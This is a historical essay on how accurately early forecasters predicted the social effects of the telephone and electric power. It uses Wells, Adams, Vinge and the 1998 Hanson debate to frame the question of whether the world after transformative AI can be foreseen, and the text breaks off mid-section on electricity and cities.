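# How well earlier forecasters foresaw the social effects of the telephone, electricity, the car, nuclear weapons and the internet

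## The claim that the future beyond a great change is unknowable, and how to test it

Engineers, salesmen, novelists, journalists and officials published early forecasts of how the telephone, electric power, the car, nuclear weapons and the internet would change the way people live, work, travel, govern and fight. Enough time has passed to compare much of what they expected with what happened. That comparison is useful now because researchers disagree about whether anyone can say much in advance about the world that would follow transformative AI. Many of them expect such AI, meaning artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

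The horizon claim is that nobody can foresee, even in outline, what follows a certain technological change. The rival view is that a careful person can work out the outline, though few of the details, from incentives, costs and physical limits. Both views go back more than a century.

### Wells and the heap of sand

The English novelist H. G. Wells defended foresight by analogy with geology in a 1902 lecture at the Royal Institution in London, *The Discovery of the Future* (Wells, 1913). Shakespeare's contemporaries knew the past through memory, hearsay and written records, and assumed that nobody could know anything earlier. Nineteenth-century geologists then used fossils that had been lying about all along to reconstruct animals no human had ever seen. Wells called the result the "inductive past" and proposed an inductive future. Investigators would look for causes now at work, as geologists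 had looked for fossils, and reason forwards from them.

Wells argued that a society might be easier to predict than its members. He was answering the objection that predicting what nations will do looks hopeless if nobody can be sure what a close friend will do tomorrow. When a cart tips out a load of sand, nobody can tell where a particular grain will land, but anyone who has seen sand can tell what shape the heap will be. The behavior of large numbers of people might average out in the same way.

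Averaging of this kind works only if people act independently, like grains falling onto a heap. Wells saw that they may not, because thoughts and emotions are contagious and a leader like Napoleon seems to pull everyone else along. His first answer was that he believed history would have run much the same course if Caesar, Napoleon and a few others had been swapped at birth, but he offered no real evidence for this. His second answer was that even if exceptional people do matter as much as they seem to, forecasters can still make conditional forecasts, of the form "if people do this, that will result". This answer is more modest but also more useful, since a later reader can check whether the condition came about and whether the result followed.

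Wells thought some broad developments could already be foreseen: crowded populations would spread out (a theme of his forecasts about the car), education would rise within two or three decades, and a world state would form in perhaps two hundred years, perhaps a thousand. But his method could not predict an individual's future. Nor could it rule out a new disease that killed everyone or a collision with some mass from space, possibilities he set aside by what he admitted was an act of faith. He also had no answer about what would come after mankind. He placed the world state on the brow of a hill and wrote that "we cannot see over". Even this confident case for foresight therefore accepted a limit, though a distant one.

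### Adams, von Neumann and Popper

The American historian Henry Adams reached a gloomier conclusion at almost the same time. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that most histories of the horizon claim leave him out. In an autobiographical chapter dated 1904, Adams observed that the power the world drew from coal had doubled about every ten years since 1840. He used ocean steamers as a rough check. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a ship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure once a decade gives 234 for 1835, which Adams thought near enough. He called the pattern a law of acceleration. He concluded that an American of the year 2000 would think in complexities that earlier minds could not imagine, so an American of 1900 who tried to educate that person could not know what to teach.

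Five years later Adams put dates on the idea. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", a 1909 essay printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he divided history into phases of thought and supposed that each lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. He dated the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900, so the electric phase would last √300, or about 17.5 years, and end in 1917. An "ethereal" phase would follow for √17.5, or about four years, and bring human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase had another century to run, the limit would arrive around 2025. Adams thought that what followed could be either a very long standstill or a mastery of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change of water into vapour.

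The arithmetic is worthless as evidence because the answer depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years, not seventeen and a half. The qualitative idea still stands. If change speeds up, experience goes out of date faster, and at some speed it stops being a guide.

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have had a similar thought, though only a paraphrase by his friend Ulam records it. Ulam's obituary, *John von Neumann, 1903-1957* (1958), describes a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. The term comes from mathematics, where a function near an essential singularity gets arbitrarily close to every possible value, so following the function up to that point does not show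 what value it should take there.

Von Neumann's published claim is more cautious, and it is easier to test because it can be checked against the historical record. In a 1955 *Fortune* article, which the Institute for Advanced Study reprints in *Of Historical Note*, he wrote that even smaller technological changes than those then expected transform political and social relations. He added that experience showed these transformations are "not a priori predictable" and that most first guesses about them are wrong.

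The philosopher Karl Popper made an argument against predicting history that doesn't depend on how past forecasts turned out. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second step, which holds because anyone who could state the content of a future discovery would already have made it.

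Popper's argument is hard to fault, but it covers less than it first appears to. He allowed that a social scientist can still predict what will happen under stated conditions, which is close to the fallback that Wells had accepted. The argument also applies mainly to inventions that nobody has made yet. Someone writing about the telephone in 1880 only had to foresee what people would do with it, because it already existed. The difficulty returns when a technology's effects depend on later inventions that combine with it, which is a reason to expect long-range forecasts to be less accurate than short-range ones.

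### Vinge's wall and the predictions around it

The horizon claim, that the future beyond a great change is unknowable, is famous today because of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create an intelligence greater than the human within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point "where our old models must be discarded". He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction, whose job was to work out what technology might do, had encountered it first and increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

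Vinge's reason differs from Adams's. Speed matters in Vinge's paper, but he argues that the future beyond the change is unknowable because the agents shaping it will be more intelligent than the forecaster. Whether anyone can predict what a more intelligent agent will do is a separate question, but the paper makes a striking number of firm predictions.

Several of Vinge's predictions are structural, meaning that he derived them from pressures that act on everyone. He argued that no ban on advanced automation would hold, because the advantage it gives in trade, war and even art is so great that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He applied the same reasoning to built-in safety rules, arguing that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would favour the rivals. Fisher and Severini note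 that this appeal to competition was new in 1993; it does not appear in a short piece Vinge published ten years earlier. Vinge also expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite.

These forecasts concern the period before the change, so they do not contradict the claim that what follows is unknowable. But Vinge also made predictions about what comes after it. He expected the minds of that time to communicate much faster than speech allows and to copy and merge parts of themselves, and he thought they would still find uses for machines of merely human ability. He urged people to set the starting conditions well, though he admitted that it might be unclear how to do so. That advice makes sense only if people's actions before the change affect what follows in ways they can partly understand.

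### How "unknowable" softened in 1998

The economist Robin Hanson pressed on this point five years later by inviting 34 people to comment on the idea, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed on an email list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept capable people from thinking past a certain date. He also attacked the comparison behind it, that superhuman minds would be to humans as humans are to goldfish. Goldfish cannot reason abstractly, and Hanson held that a creature that can should be able to understand higher minds at least in a general way, if slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the commentators, added that anyone who really believed in total unpredictability would have no reason to steer the change, since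 no action would have foreseeable results beyond it.

Vinge admitted to having no "killer argument" against Hanson. He restated the claim to say that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past ones. He called this the mild form and thought it very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He suggested, for instance, that the part of a superhuman mind that makes decisions might be no deeper than a person, but draw on extraordinarily good intuition.

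In *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally and turned to the question of timing. In a message that Hanson passed to the list on 16 September, Vinge explained that his two starting points, that superhuman intelligence is plausible and that its progress would be harder to understand, left the shape of the later world entirely open. Hanson gave up and concluded, in a message that Lorrey (1998) quoted that day, that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little unfair, but it points to a real problem, because a claim of unknowability weakened enough for everyone to accept may no longer rule anything out.

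In a later reply, which Hanson posted on 19 September, Vinge wrote that the flexible human mind could adjust to past technological horizons, but that the coming change would very likely be greater in kind. If so, past cases such as the telephone and the car cannot refute him. They can test the claims of Adams, who was writing about coal and electricity, and of von Neumann in 1955, who generalised from experience of smaller changes. They can also show how foresight degrades as a change gets bigger, which is indirect evidence about Vinge's claim.

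### What the strong and weak claims would lead one to expect

The strong horizon claim is that nobody can know anything about what follows the change. If it held for past technologies, forecasts of their effects would have been no more accurate than guesses, however carefully they were argued, and no kind of forecast would have been more accurate than another.

The weak claim is that people can know much less than usual about the future beyond a great change. If it is true, forecasters should have had some successes, but fewer as they moved further from the device itself and further ahead in time. Wells would have expected forecasters to get the broad outline right and the particulars wrong, which in practice may look much the same. Moderate pessimists and moderate optimists therefore disagree about how much of the outline forecasters can get right, and in which subjects. We can answer that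 question by checking old forecasts.

A single correct forecast proves very little. If eight people each toss a coin to predict whether an invention will make cities denser or more spread out, the chance that at least one of them is right is 255 in 256. Thousands of people write about every new machine, so someone will have predicted almost any outcome. Forecasts count against the strong claim only if forecasters succeed more often than guessers would, or for reasons that guessers would not have had.

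### Kinds of forecast

Four terms make the comparison easier, and the household refrigerator can illustrate all of them.

A direct effect is what a technology does for its users. For example, a refrigerator keeps milk fresh for a week. An indirect effect follows once many people use the technology and institutions adjust to it. For example, families with refrigerators shop weekly instead of daily, and corner dairies close.

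An adoption forecast is a prediction of whether, when and how widely people will use a technology, such as "half the households in this town will own a refrigerator within ten years". Someone can get this right without foreseeing that refrigerators will hurt the local dairy's business, or can foresee the harm to the dairy but be wrong by twenty years about refrigerator sales.

A prediction on any subject is structural if the forecaster bases it on incentives, costs or physical limits that act on everyone. An example is "Once one grocer can sell chilled meat, the grocer across the road will have to buy a cold cabinet too." This doesn't depend on either grocer's character, and it would hold in most towns. The categories overlap, since this example is also an adoption forecast, and a structural argument can lead to a prediction of either a direct or an indirect effect.

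### Grading a forecast

Most forecasts are partly right and partly wrong. Someone might have correctly predicted that refrigerators would hurt the corner dairy, but wrongly expected this to take fifty years and to happen because powdered milk became fashionable. The same five questions apply to every forecast in the five cases, and each question needs a separate answer.

| Element | Question | What counts as right |
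|---|---|---|
| Direction | Did the forecaster say which way things would move? | The thing in question grew, shrank, appeared or vanished as forecast |
| Size | How large did the forecaster expect the effect to be? | Within about a factor of two where there are numbers; otherwise words such as "most" or "a few" fit the outcome |
| Date | When did the forecaster expect it? | The actual wait was between half and twice the forecast one |
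| Moral character | Did the forecaster expect good or harm, and for whom? | Those people mostly did gain, or suffer, in the way forecast |
| Reason | Why did the forecaster expect it? | The cause given was the one that did the work |

If a forecaster gave no date or no size, that question stays blank and doesn't count as a failure. A conditional forecast gets a grade only if its condition came about. This matters most for warnings, because if people heed a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, its absence doesn't prove the warner right or wrong.

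The question about moral character is the least objective of the five, since people who lived through the same change often disagree about whether it did them good. It helps distinguish two errors that are easily confused. A forecaster can misjudge what will happen, or can predict it accurately but misjudge how people will feel about it afterward.

The question about reasons is the most useful for telling foresight from luck. Someone can predict the direction of a change by chance, but a forecaster who also correctly identifies its cause has shown some understanding of the process, which might carry over to forecasts about a new technology.

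Adams's forecasts are a good trial case. He was right about the direction of change, since people went on commanding more and more power. His date was wrong, because thought did not reach its limit in 1921, and his reasoning rested on a square root he had no grounds for using. He also overestimated the size of the change when he forecast that any American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

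### Hindsight selection

All of this requires a fair sample of forecasts, which is hard to get. Hindsight selection distorts the sample when people remember forecasts because they came true or failed memorably. If a newspaper once printed 1,000 predictions about a new machine and 400 came true, a book of famous blunders could quote twenty of the 600 failures, and a book on neglected prophets could quote twenty of the 400 successes. Their readers would see success rates of zero and 100 per cent, though both books quoted accurately. The first book would make the strong horizon claim look obviously right, and the second would do the same for Wells.

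The history of the horizon claim includes forecasts by Adams and von Neumann. Fisher and Severini, in a paper dated January 2025, report that Adams expected technological progress to become a straight line to infinity "by or before the year 2025". The match with the paper's date is less striking because 2025 came from an alternative calculation, and Adams's main one gave 1921. Ulam, a friend of von Neumann, recalled after his death that most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but that his fear of another calamity almost immediately afterwards proved wrong. This is some evidence that a very able person could forecast politics, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate because Ulam didn't list the guesses or count the misses.

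The best way to avoid selecting forecasts by their outcomes is to choose whole sets, such as everything in one book or every answer to one survey, before looking at what happened. Original wording and dates matter too, because predictions tend to become more precise when retold. Even a complete set of printed forecasts leaves out the many people who expected a new machine to change very little and saw no reason to write that down.

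## The telephone

Old forecasts about the telephone are unusually well documented because Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), searched for them. He had experience with large collections of text. Etheredge (1997) recalls in *What Next?* that Pool had worked on a study of 19,553 newspaper editorials, which people coded by hand for 416 political symbols.

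### Pool's collection

MIT marked the telephone's centenary in 1976 with seminars, and the papers became the anthology *The Social Impact of the Telephone* (1977). In one essay, Pool and several colleagues examined which forecasts from 1876 up to the Second World War had been good, which had gone wrong, and why. Pool's *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) extended the work into a retrospective technology assessment, a study that compares old forecasts about a technology with its actual effects.

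Elon University, which later ran a similar project on early internet predictions, summarises the predictions about the telephone that Pool recorded. People said that it would strengthen democracy, take business from the post office, draw people out of the cities, change how armies fight and bring about world peace. They also said it would help both the police and criminals.

Such claims are hard to check. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* quotes Pool's remark that "aft-casts" are "almost as hard as forecasts". To say whether the telephone drew people out of the cities, one needs to know how the cities would have grown without it. Pool's comparison is therefore more reliable for direct effects and adoption than for changes in neighbourhoods or families.

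Pool found that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with an understanding of the market, and that most of them worked in the telephone business. Historians, social scientists and journalists wrote a good deal about the telephone but made very few significant forecasts. The idea that the telephone would defeat crime, for example, came from journalists and reformers. Neither the system's developers nor experts in law enforcement had promised this.

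### Bell, Vail and Carty

On 10 March 1876, the day of the first successful call, Alexander Graham Bell wrote that telegraph wires would one day be "laid on to houses just like water or gas", so that friends could talk without leaving home (quoted in IEEE's *Alexander Graham Bell*). In March 1878, he expanded on the comparison in a letter from London to the organisers of a new telephone company. He described cables running under or above the streets, with branch wires to houses, shops and factories, and meeting at a central office where an operator could connect any two subscribers. Other wires would link the central offices of different cities. Bell admitted that the plan was not yet practical, but advised the company to make all its arrangements with that goal in mind.

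At the time, most customers leased telephones in pairs, for a private line between, say, a home and an office. Connecting 21 subscribers to one another by private line takes 210 lines, and connecting a thousand takes almost half a million. A central office needs at most one line for each subscriber. Bell's forecast was structural in that the same arithmetic applied to any telephone system meant to connect everybody.

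The forecast in the London letter was also less of a leap than it looks, because exchanges already existed by then. A burglar-alarm operator in Boston had linked five banks through a switch in May 1877, according to *The History of the Telephone* (1910), an admiring account by the journalist Casson. *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History* dates the first commercial switchboard, in New Haven, to 28 January 1878. It served 21 telephones on eight lines. Bell foresaw that exchanges would become the normal way to use a telephone and would connect to one another. The remark of 1876 is the more impressive forecast, since nobody had yet built an exchange of any kind.

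Theodore Vail, who became the Bell company's general manager in 1878, had run the American railway mail, so he already thought about communication on a national scale. A year later he told the company's agents of a plan to connect the cities in a "grand telephonic system", as Casson relates in the chapter *The Expansion of the Business*. Most telephone men thought this was just talk. The United States got its transcontinental line in 1915.

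John J. Carty, the company's chief engineer, told Casson around 1910 that he could see a universal American system "in the very near future", and that people would eventually talk across oceans. Wires already ran to San Francisco, but nobody could yet make speech carry that far. Carty's engineers managed it five years later, and commercial calls between New York and London began in 1927. Carty also wrote that a world telephone system would make a common language necessary and join all peoples in one brotherhood, with a great voice proclaiming peace on earth. The world system was built, but no common language or peace followed. Carty knew what the equipment could do and who would pay for it, but that gave him no special insight into why nations fight.

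The company also employed planners to make forecasts. Casson describes a "foresight department" that planned fifteen or twenty years ahead and left half of New York's cable ducts empty because it expected the city to have eight million people in 1928. The 1930 census counted 6.9 million. The forecast was fairly close, and an overestimate is unsurprising from a department that, by Casson's account, allowed for growth but never for shrinkage.

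### The people who said no

On 2 May 1879, a member of a House of Commons committee asked William Preece, electrician to the British Post Office, whether the public would largely adopt the telephone. Futility Closet's *Hello?* (2009) reprints his reply, "I think not." Preece suspected that reports of its use in America were a little exaggerated, and said America needed telephones more because Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys.

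Preece's remark about errand boys is a reasonable argument about costs, though people usually quote it as a joke. A machine that saves labour is worth less where labour is cheap. Preece was wrong about whether the British public would eventually adopt the telephone, but he correctly predicted that America would take to it faster. Casson reckoned in 1910 that the United States had twice as many telephones as all other countries combined. It is less clear whether cheap messengers were the cause. *Troublesome telephony*, a study of early British users, disputes the standard story of British backwardness and reports that customers such as Clifford Dunn, a Leeds solicitor, often found the telephone less intuitive and less useful than they had expected. Preece's employer also ran the country's telegraphs, which gave it a motive to doubt a rival technology.

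Elisha Gray, who came within hours of beating Bell to the patent office, knew as much about the technology as anyone alive, but in November 1876 he called the telephone beautiful as a scientific toy but "of no commercial value". That same year, William Orton turned down Bell's patents at $100,000. Orton was president of the telegraph company Western Union, which had more than 7,000 offices and handled nearly 20 million messages a year, and he knew the market for messages better than anyone. Western Union soon changed course, after a subsidiary reported that telephones were replacing some of its printing telegraphs. It set up its own telephone company and opened an exchange in San Francisco in February 1878.

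IEEE quotes a harsher dismissal from an 1876 Western Union report, which calls the idea "idiotic on the face of it". Elon University reproduces more of the report but warns that some people believe it to be apocryphal. A failed forecast can be so satisfying that people keep repeating it without being sure that anyone made it, which is an extreme form of hindsight selection.

An assistant postmaster general was dismayed that Vail was leaving a sound government job for a "Yankee notion", the telephone. In a good-natured warning, he predicted that within a year or two there would be more telephone companies than sewing machine companies. After Bell's patents expired in the 1890s, about six thousand independent telephone companies did spring up. Many went bankrupt, and Vail's company absorbed much of the rest.

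### Music and news by wire

Many people in the nineteenth century expected the telephone to carry entertainment to audiences, as radio later did. At the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876, Bell impressed the judges by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy, and a later demonstration sent "Yankee Doodle" from an organ in Boston to an audience in New York. The novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people in slippers and dressing gowns choosing among the public entertainments of every city on earth.

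For a while this looked like a good forecast. American Heritage describes a telephone newspaper that Theodore Puskas founded in Hungary in 1893. It eventually had more than six thousand subscribers, who heard news, share prices and parliamentary reports by day, and theatre, concerts and lectures in the evening. Some had a phonograph that started recording at the first sound on the line, so they could hear the news later.

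Then radio delivered the same programmes without a wire to every house, and telephone broadcasting shrank to recorded time and weather announcements. The forecasters were right that people wanted distant music and news at home, but wrong that the telephone would deliver them, because a later invention did so more cheaply. Popper's argument about future discoveries is consistent with this kind of failure.

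The writer S. C. Gilfillan did better in 1912 by focusing on the use more than the device. He thought that either talking pictures or "electric vision" joined to the telephone would let millions of people watch the same performance, and he promised a home theatre by 1930. He was right about the use but a generation too early. By 1930, talking pictures had reached cinemas and about two in five American homes had a radio, but most homes had no television until the 1950s.

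### Forecasters who built the system

An obvious objection to Pool's finding is that Bell, Vail and Carty helped bring about what they predicted, so their accuracy is weak evidence of skill at forecasting. Bell's letter of 1878 advised a company on what to build. Vail reserved for the parent company the right to connect one city with another, standardised the equipment by controlling the factories, and later bought up competitors. When Carty predicted a line across the continent, his own staff were trying to make it work.

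England provides a partial test of whether Bell's forecast of a switched telephone network came true only because he worked to build it. He described the network there and tried to start a business, but failed, and Casson says he came home discouraged, ill and out of money. Other people opened telephone exchanges in Britain from 1879 anyway. Stockholm had a tower carrying 5,000 telephone lines by about 1895, and in America Western Union built exchanges while it was trying to crush Bell. Since rivals and strangers built the same thing, Bell's own efforts can't be the whole explanation, and switched networks would have been built without him.

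The objection is stronger against forecasts of the industry's structure. Casson predicted in 1910 that the American system would be a national monopoly under public supervision. He reasoned that two telephone companies in one town are of little use to anyone whose friends and customers are split between them. By his count, 250,000 Americans were paying for two telephones. The forecast held until the government broke up the Bell System in 1984. But Vail was already absorbing the independent companies as Casson wrote, so nobody can say how much of the outcome was due to economics and how much to Vail.

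Builders can also be wrong about things they don't control. An account of the telephone's progress, reproduced in NCpedia's *Primary Source*, reported more than 17 million telephones in the United States in 1926, one for every seven people. It reported no saturation point in sight and predicted that the industry would grow as long as the country did. Yet by 1940 a million fewer American farms had telephones than in 1920. At least a third of the farm homes that had once had a telephone gave it up.

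Preece best illustrates another difficulty with Pool's explanation. He had technical knowledge and reasoned about the market, yet gave the wrong answer. He may have looked only at the market of 1879 and ignored what cheaper and better service would do to it, but it's easy to decide afterwards that whoever turned out to be right had the better view of the market. Pool's rule fits Gray and Orton, who each had only one of the two strengths it requires, but it rests on a few people in one industry. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found at best a weak link between expertise and accuracy across many technologies.

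### Skyscrapers and suburbs

Casson declined to say whether the telephone did more to concentrate people or to scatter them, writing that nobody had examined the question. He was sure that it had made the skyscraper possible, because without it every message to and from a tall building would have needed a messenger and a place in the lift. Others argued that the telephone made it less important for businesses and government offices to be in the centre of town.

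Both arguments are sound. The telephone makes it easier to deal with people who are elsewhere. A manufacturer who once needed an office beside his factory can move the office downtown, near the banks and the lawyers, and supervise the factory by telephone. The factory can then move to cheap land on the edge of the city. Casson describes a foreman underground at a Pittsburgh coal company talking to the president of the Steel Trust on the twenty-first floor of a New York skyscraper. Such a call helps sustain both the Manhattan office and a workplace hundreds of miles away.

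A forecaster in 1880 could have understood exactly what the telephone would do for a business and still not have known whether cities would become denser, because that also depended on land prices, lifts, steel frames and the cost of travel. The effect on crime was similarly hard to predict, since a telephone is as useful to a burglar's lookout as to a householder calling the police. When a technology has opposing effects, a forecaster who correctly predicts the net effect may have understood no more than one who gets it wrong.

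### Family, class and courtship

Carolyn Marvin's *When Old Technologies Were New* (1988) draws heavily on the electrical trade press to describe how people in the late nineteenth century talked about electric communication. Marvin found that much of their worry was about who could now speak to whom. In a respectable household, the servant who answered the front door and the parents in the parlour controlled who could reach a daughter, but a telephone call bypassed them. Calls could also come from social inferiors whom no servant would have admitted, and an operator could overhear a family quarrel.

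The *Boston Times*, which Casson quotes in *The Building of the Business*, joked that a fellow could now "court his girl in China as well as in East Boston", and professed to fear the power the telephone would give mothers-in-law. Other people were serious. Graham Rayman, in an essay on the old telephone debates, reports that the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's society, asked whether the telephone would break up home life, make people lazy and stop them visiting their friends. Commentators disagreed about whether it would lower class barriers or reinforce them, and some feared it would help people conceal affairs.

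It is hard to establish how much of this happened. The historian Claude Fischer studied how Americans used the telephone and, in Rayman's summary of *America Calling* (1992), concluded that nobody could prove any of the great social changes forecast for it. Fischer thought that Americans had used it to "more vigorously pursue their characteristic ways of life". This weakens the forecasts of a revolution, both hopeful and fearful, but does not show that they were wrong. Courtship, for instance, did move out of the parlour in those decades, but cars and cinemas were spreading too, and no one can separate the telephone's effect from theirs. In its early years the telephone probably disturbed class boundaries less than people had feared, if only because so many of the callers whom the wealthy dreaded did not have one.

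The worry about eavesdropping was correct from the start, and anyone could have predicted the problem from the equipment. Several households often shared one line, so neighbours could listen in, and so could the operators who connected the calls. But the telephone also gave people a new kind of privacy, because a call left nothing in writing and spared them some unannounced visits from relatives.

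## Electrification

Electric power was harder to forecast than the telephone because it had no single use. It could light a room, drive a lathe, pull a train or smelt aluminium, so a forecaster had to guess which uses would spread before predicting how they would affect cities or families. Thomas Edison's company began selling current in lower Manhattan in 1882. Within about ten years, engineers, novelists and politicians had published forecasts on most of these subjects.

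### Signals through fog

In *Future Electrical Development* (1892), Elihu Thomson, an inventor whose company had just merged with Edison's to form General Electric, expected telegraph lines to become faster, cheaper and more reliable and to carry more messages at once. He foresaw no great revolution in telegraphy, but he hoped that people might soon signal without wires for a mile or so through fog, which would make navigation safer. They would need electric waves like those of light but vibrating much more slowly, at several million times a second, with reflectors to aim them and an instrument to detect them, and nobody yet had suitable equipment.

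Nine years later, Guglielmo Marconi picked up a wireless signal from across the Atlantic. Thomson was right about the principle, and shipping companies were among the first customers, but he underestimated the distance by a factor of about two thousand.

The chemist William Crookes suggested in 1892 that wireless telegraphy was close. *Electrical futures past* (Gooday, 2005) reports that he used the same article to propose that electricians control the weather, so that it rained only at night, and protect crops from insects and fungi. The journalist William Stead mocked him for it. Heinrich Hertz had already made and detected electric waves in a laboratory, while nobody had controlled the weather, but the two ideas may have seemed equally fanciful to a magazine reader.

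### What 74 Americans expected of the 1990s

At the end of 1892 the American Press Association, which supplied ready-made articles to newspapers, asked 74 well-known Americans to describe the country a hundred years later. They could choose from a long list of questions on subjects from prisons and divorce to new inventions and the "servant problem". Newspapers printed the answers in weekly instalments before a world's fair opened in Chicago in May 1893. All but six of the contributors were white men, according to American Heritage's *Predicting the Present* (2025). The association chose them before anyone could know who would be right, so the full set of answers largely avoids hindsight selection, although people writing about it are tempted to quote the most striking ones.

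Charles Foster, the Secretary of the Treasury, did well on electricity. He predicted that it would become much cheaper and therefore be used everywhere, in lifts, rapid transit, household conveniences and "all sorts of machinery". By 1993 a kilowatt-hour cost an American household about eight cents, roughly half the 1902 price even before adjusting for inflation. American Heritage finds only one miss in Foster's list, the electric carriage. That prediction is now belatedly coming true, as more than one in five new cars sold worldwide in 2024 were battery-electric or plug-in hybrid.

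Felix Oswald, a doctor who wrote popular science, predicted in *300,000,000 Americans* (1893) that people would cool "millions of dwelling houses" in summer just as they heated them in winter. By 1993 about two-thirds of American homes had air conditioning. Oswald also argued that the population would not exceed 300 million, and in 1993 it was about 258 million. He rejected the British statesman William Gladstone's forecast of 600 million, which extended the growth of the previous century, because the same method would make a young pine tree a mile high by age twenty.

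Materials and storage were harder to predict. The historian John Clark Ridpath thought aluminium would replace iron as iron had replaced bronze. The American Physical Society's *Today Then* (1995), a physicist's review of the collected answers, calls this one of the more prescient forecasts. That seems generous, since the world still made more than thirty times as much steel as aluminium, by weight, in 1993. The journalist J. H. Beadle declared that none of the forecasts would come true in its essential details, but he also predicted that a farmer might plough his fields and heat his house with a battery the size of a brick. A modern battery of that size holds roughly a kilowatt-hour, enough to run a small electric heater for an hour.

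The contributors disagreed about electric trains, and their reasons are unusually easy to check. Foster expected the trains to reach 100 miles an hour and travel from New York to Chicago in seven or eight hours. Thomson also expected fast electric trains, because a steam locomotive has heavy parts that must continually stop and reverse, while an electric motor only rotates. A newspaper reported his argument under the headline *Electricity Taking the Place of Steam*.

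George Westinghouse, who had made his fortune from railway brakes and also sold electrical equipment, stood to gain from fast electric trains but doubted that they would pay. He wrote that even a perfect brake could slow a train by only about three miles an hour each second. At that rate, a train doing 40 miles an hour stops in about 400 feet, but one doing 90 needs almost 2,000. He expected railways to settle for a steady 40 miles an hour, which would get a train from New York to Chicago in a little over 20 hours.

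The direct train took nearly that long a century later. But in Japan, electric trains have run at about 130 miles an hour since 1964. Engineers there built a line without level crossings and put signals in the driver's cab, so a train no longer had to stop within the distance its driver could see. Westinghouse was right about the physical limit, but his conclusion held only for railways like the ones he knew.

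Most of the quoted forecasts about politics, crime and war were badly wrong. In the first instalment, *A Century of Growth* (1893), the preacher T. De Witt Talmage expected the golden rule to bring peace between capital and labour. Terence Powderly, leader of the Knights of Labor, a national union, wrote in his *Prediction of What the World Would Look Like in 100 Years* that there would be no very rich or very poor, that unions would disappear because nobody needed them, and that prisons would decline. In 1993 American prisons and jails held nearly 1.4 million people, about one resident in 190. Senator William Peffer forecast a working day of four or five hours and the end of war, and the railway president Erastus Wiman saw no need for a standing army by the end of the century, but the First World War began 21 years after the fair.

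The poet Ella Wheeler Wilcox thought that crime would disappear within a few generations if governments prevented criminals from having children. Dozens of American states passed sterilisation laws in the following decades, but crime did not disappear. Under these laws, doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom had committed no crime.

John Ingalls, a former senator from Kansas, was one of the few forecasters who separated material from moral progress. He foresaw cheap power, a worldwide telephone network and flights from New York to London between sunrise and sunset, though he expected them to be by airship. But he denied that any of this would much improve politics. He expected wealth to accumulate, businesses to combine and the gap between rich and poor to widen.

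Ingalls's forecast of material gains without moral ones was much better than Powderly's or Peffer's, but his reason was poor. He held that differences between people come from God and that no "act of Congress" could change them. Yet Congress created Social Security in 1935 and later made it more generous, and the poverty rate among Americans over 65 fell from 35 per cent in 1959 to 12 per cent in 1993.

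Foster reasoned from falling costs, which affect everyone who buys power, while Powderly and Peffer assumed that better schooling and greater comfort would make people behave better. American Heritage describes this belief as almost universal at the time, which may explain why many intelligent people made the same mistake.

### Selling the electric home

The people who built electrical systems were much too hopeful about dates and prices, whereas those who built the telephone system were often its best forecasters. Edison's announcement of a practical household lamp in October 1878 made gas shares fall sharply, but his company did not sell the light to homes and offices until 1882, and then at a much higher price than gas. That year the British inventor St George Lane-Fox assured a London audience that electric light from a public supply would probably cost a twelfth as much as gas.

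Gooday argues that forecasts about electricity were partly a way of creating demand. Around 1890 Arthur Kennelly, Edison's senior electrician, wrote a magazine article about burglar alarms, electric carpet sweepers and a miniature train to carry food to the dinner table. His employer needed customers to want electricity for more than light. In the 1890s the Welsbach mantle, a fabric hood that glows brightly in a gas flame, made gas lighting economical enough to compete with electric light for years longer.

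Novelists, who had no equipment to sell, chose widely different dates. John Macnie's *The Diothas* (1883) set a fully electrified world in the 96th century, and five years later Edward Bellamy set one in the year 2000. *Elektron* (Ausubel and Marchetti, 1997) reports that half of American town homes had electricity by about 1920, but that farms did not reach the same share until about 1943. The historian David Nye estimates in *Comparing the Electrical and Digital Revolutions* (After the American Century, 2025) that building the whole system took more than fifty years. Nearly all of the forecasters were right that electrification would happen, though the salesmen expected it too early and Macnie far too late.

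### The prophecy that electricity would empty the cities

The most ambitious forecast was that electricity would break up the industrial city. A steam engine drove machines through shafts and belts, which lost more power the further they ran, so the machines had to stand near the engine. Small engines wasted fuel, which favoured one large engine in a large factory. The factory needed coal, so owners built near a railway or a port, and before cheap public transport thousands of workers had to live within walking distance.

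A wire can carry power for many miles, and a small motor wastes relatively little of it. A workshop of twenty people in a village can therefore use the same power as a large mill in Manchester. This reasoning is sound, but many writers also assumed that factories would leave the cities once power no longer tied them there.

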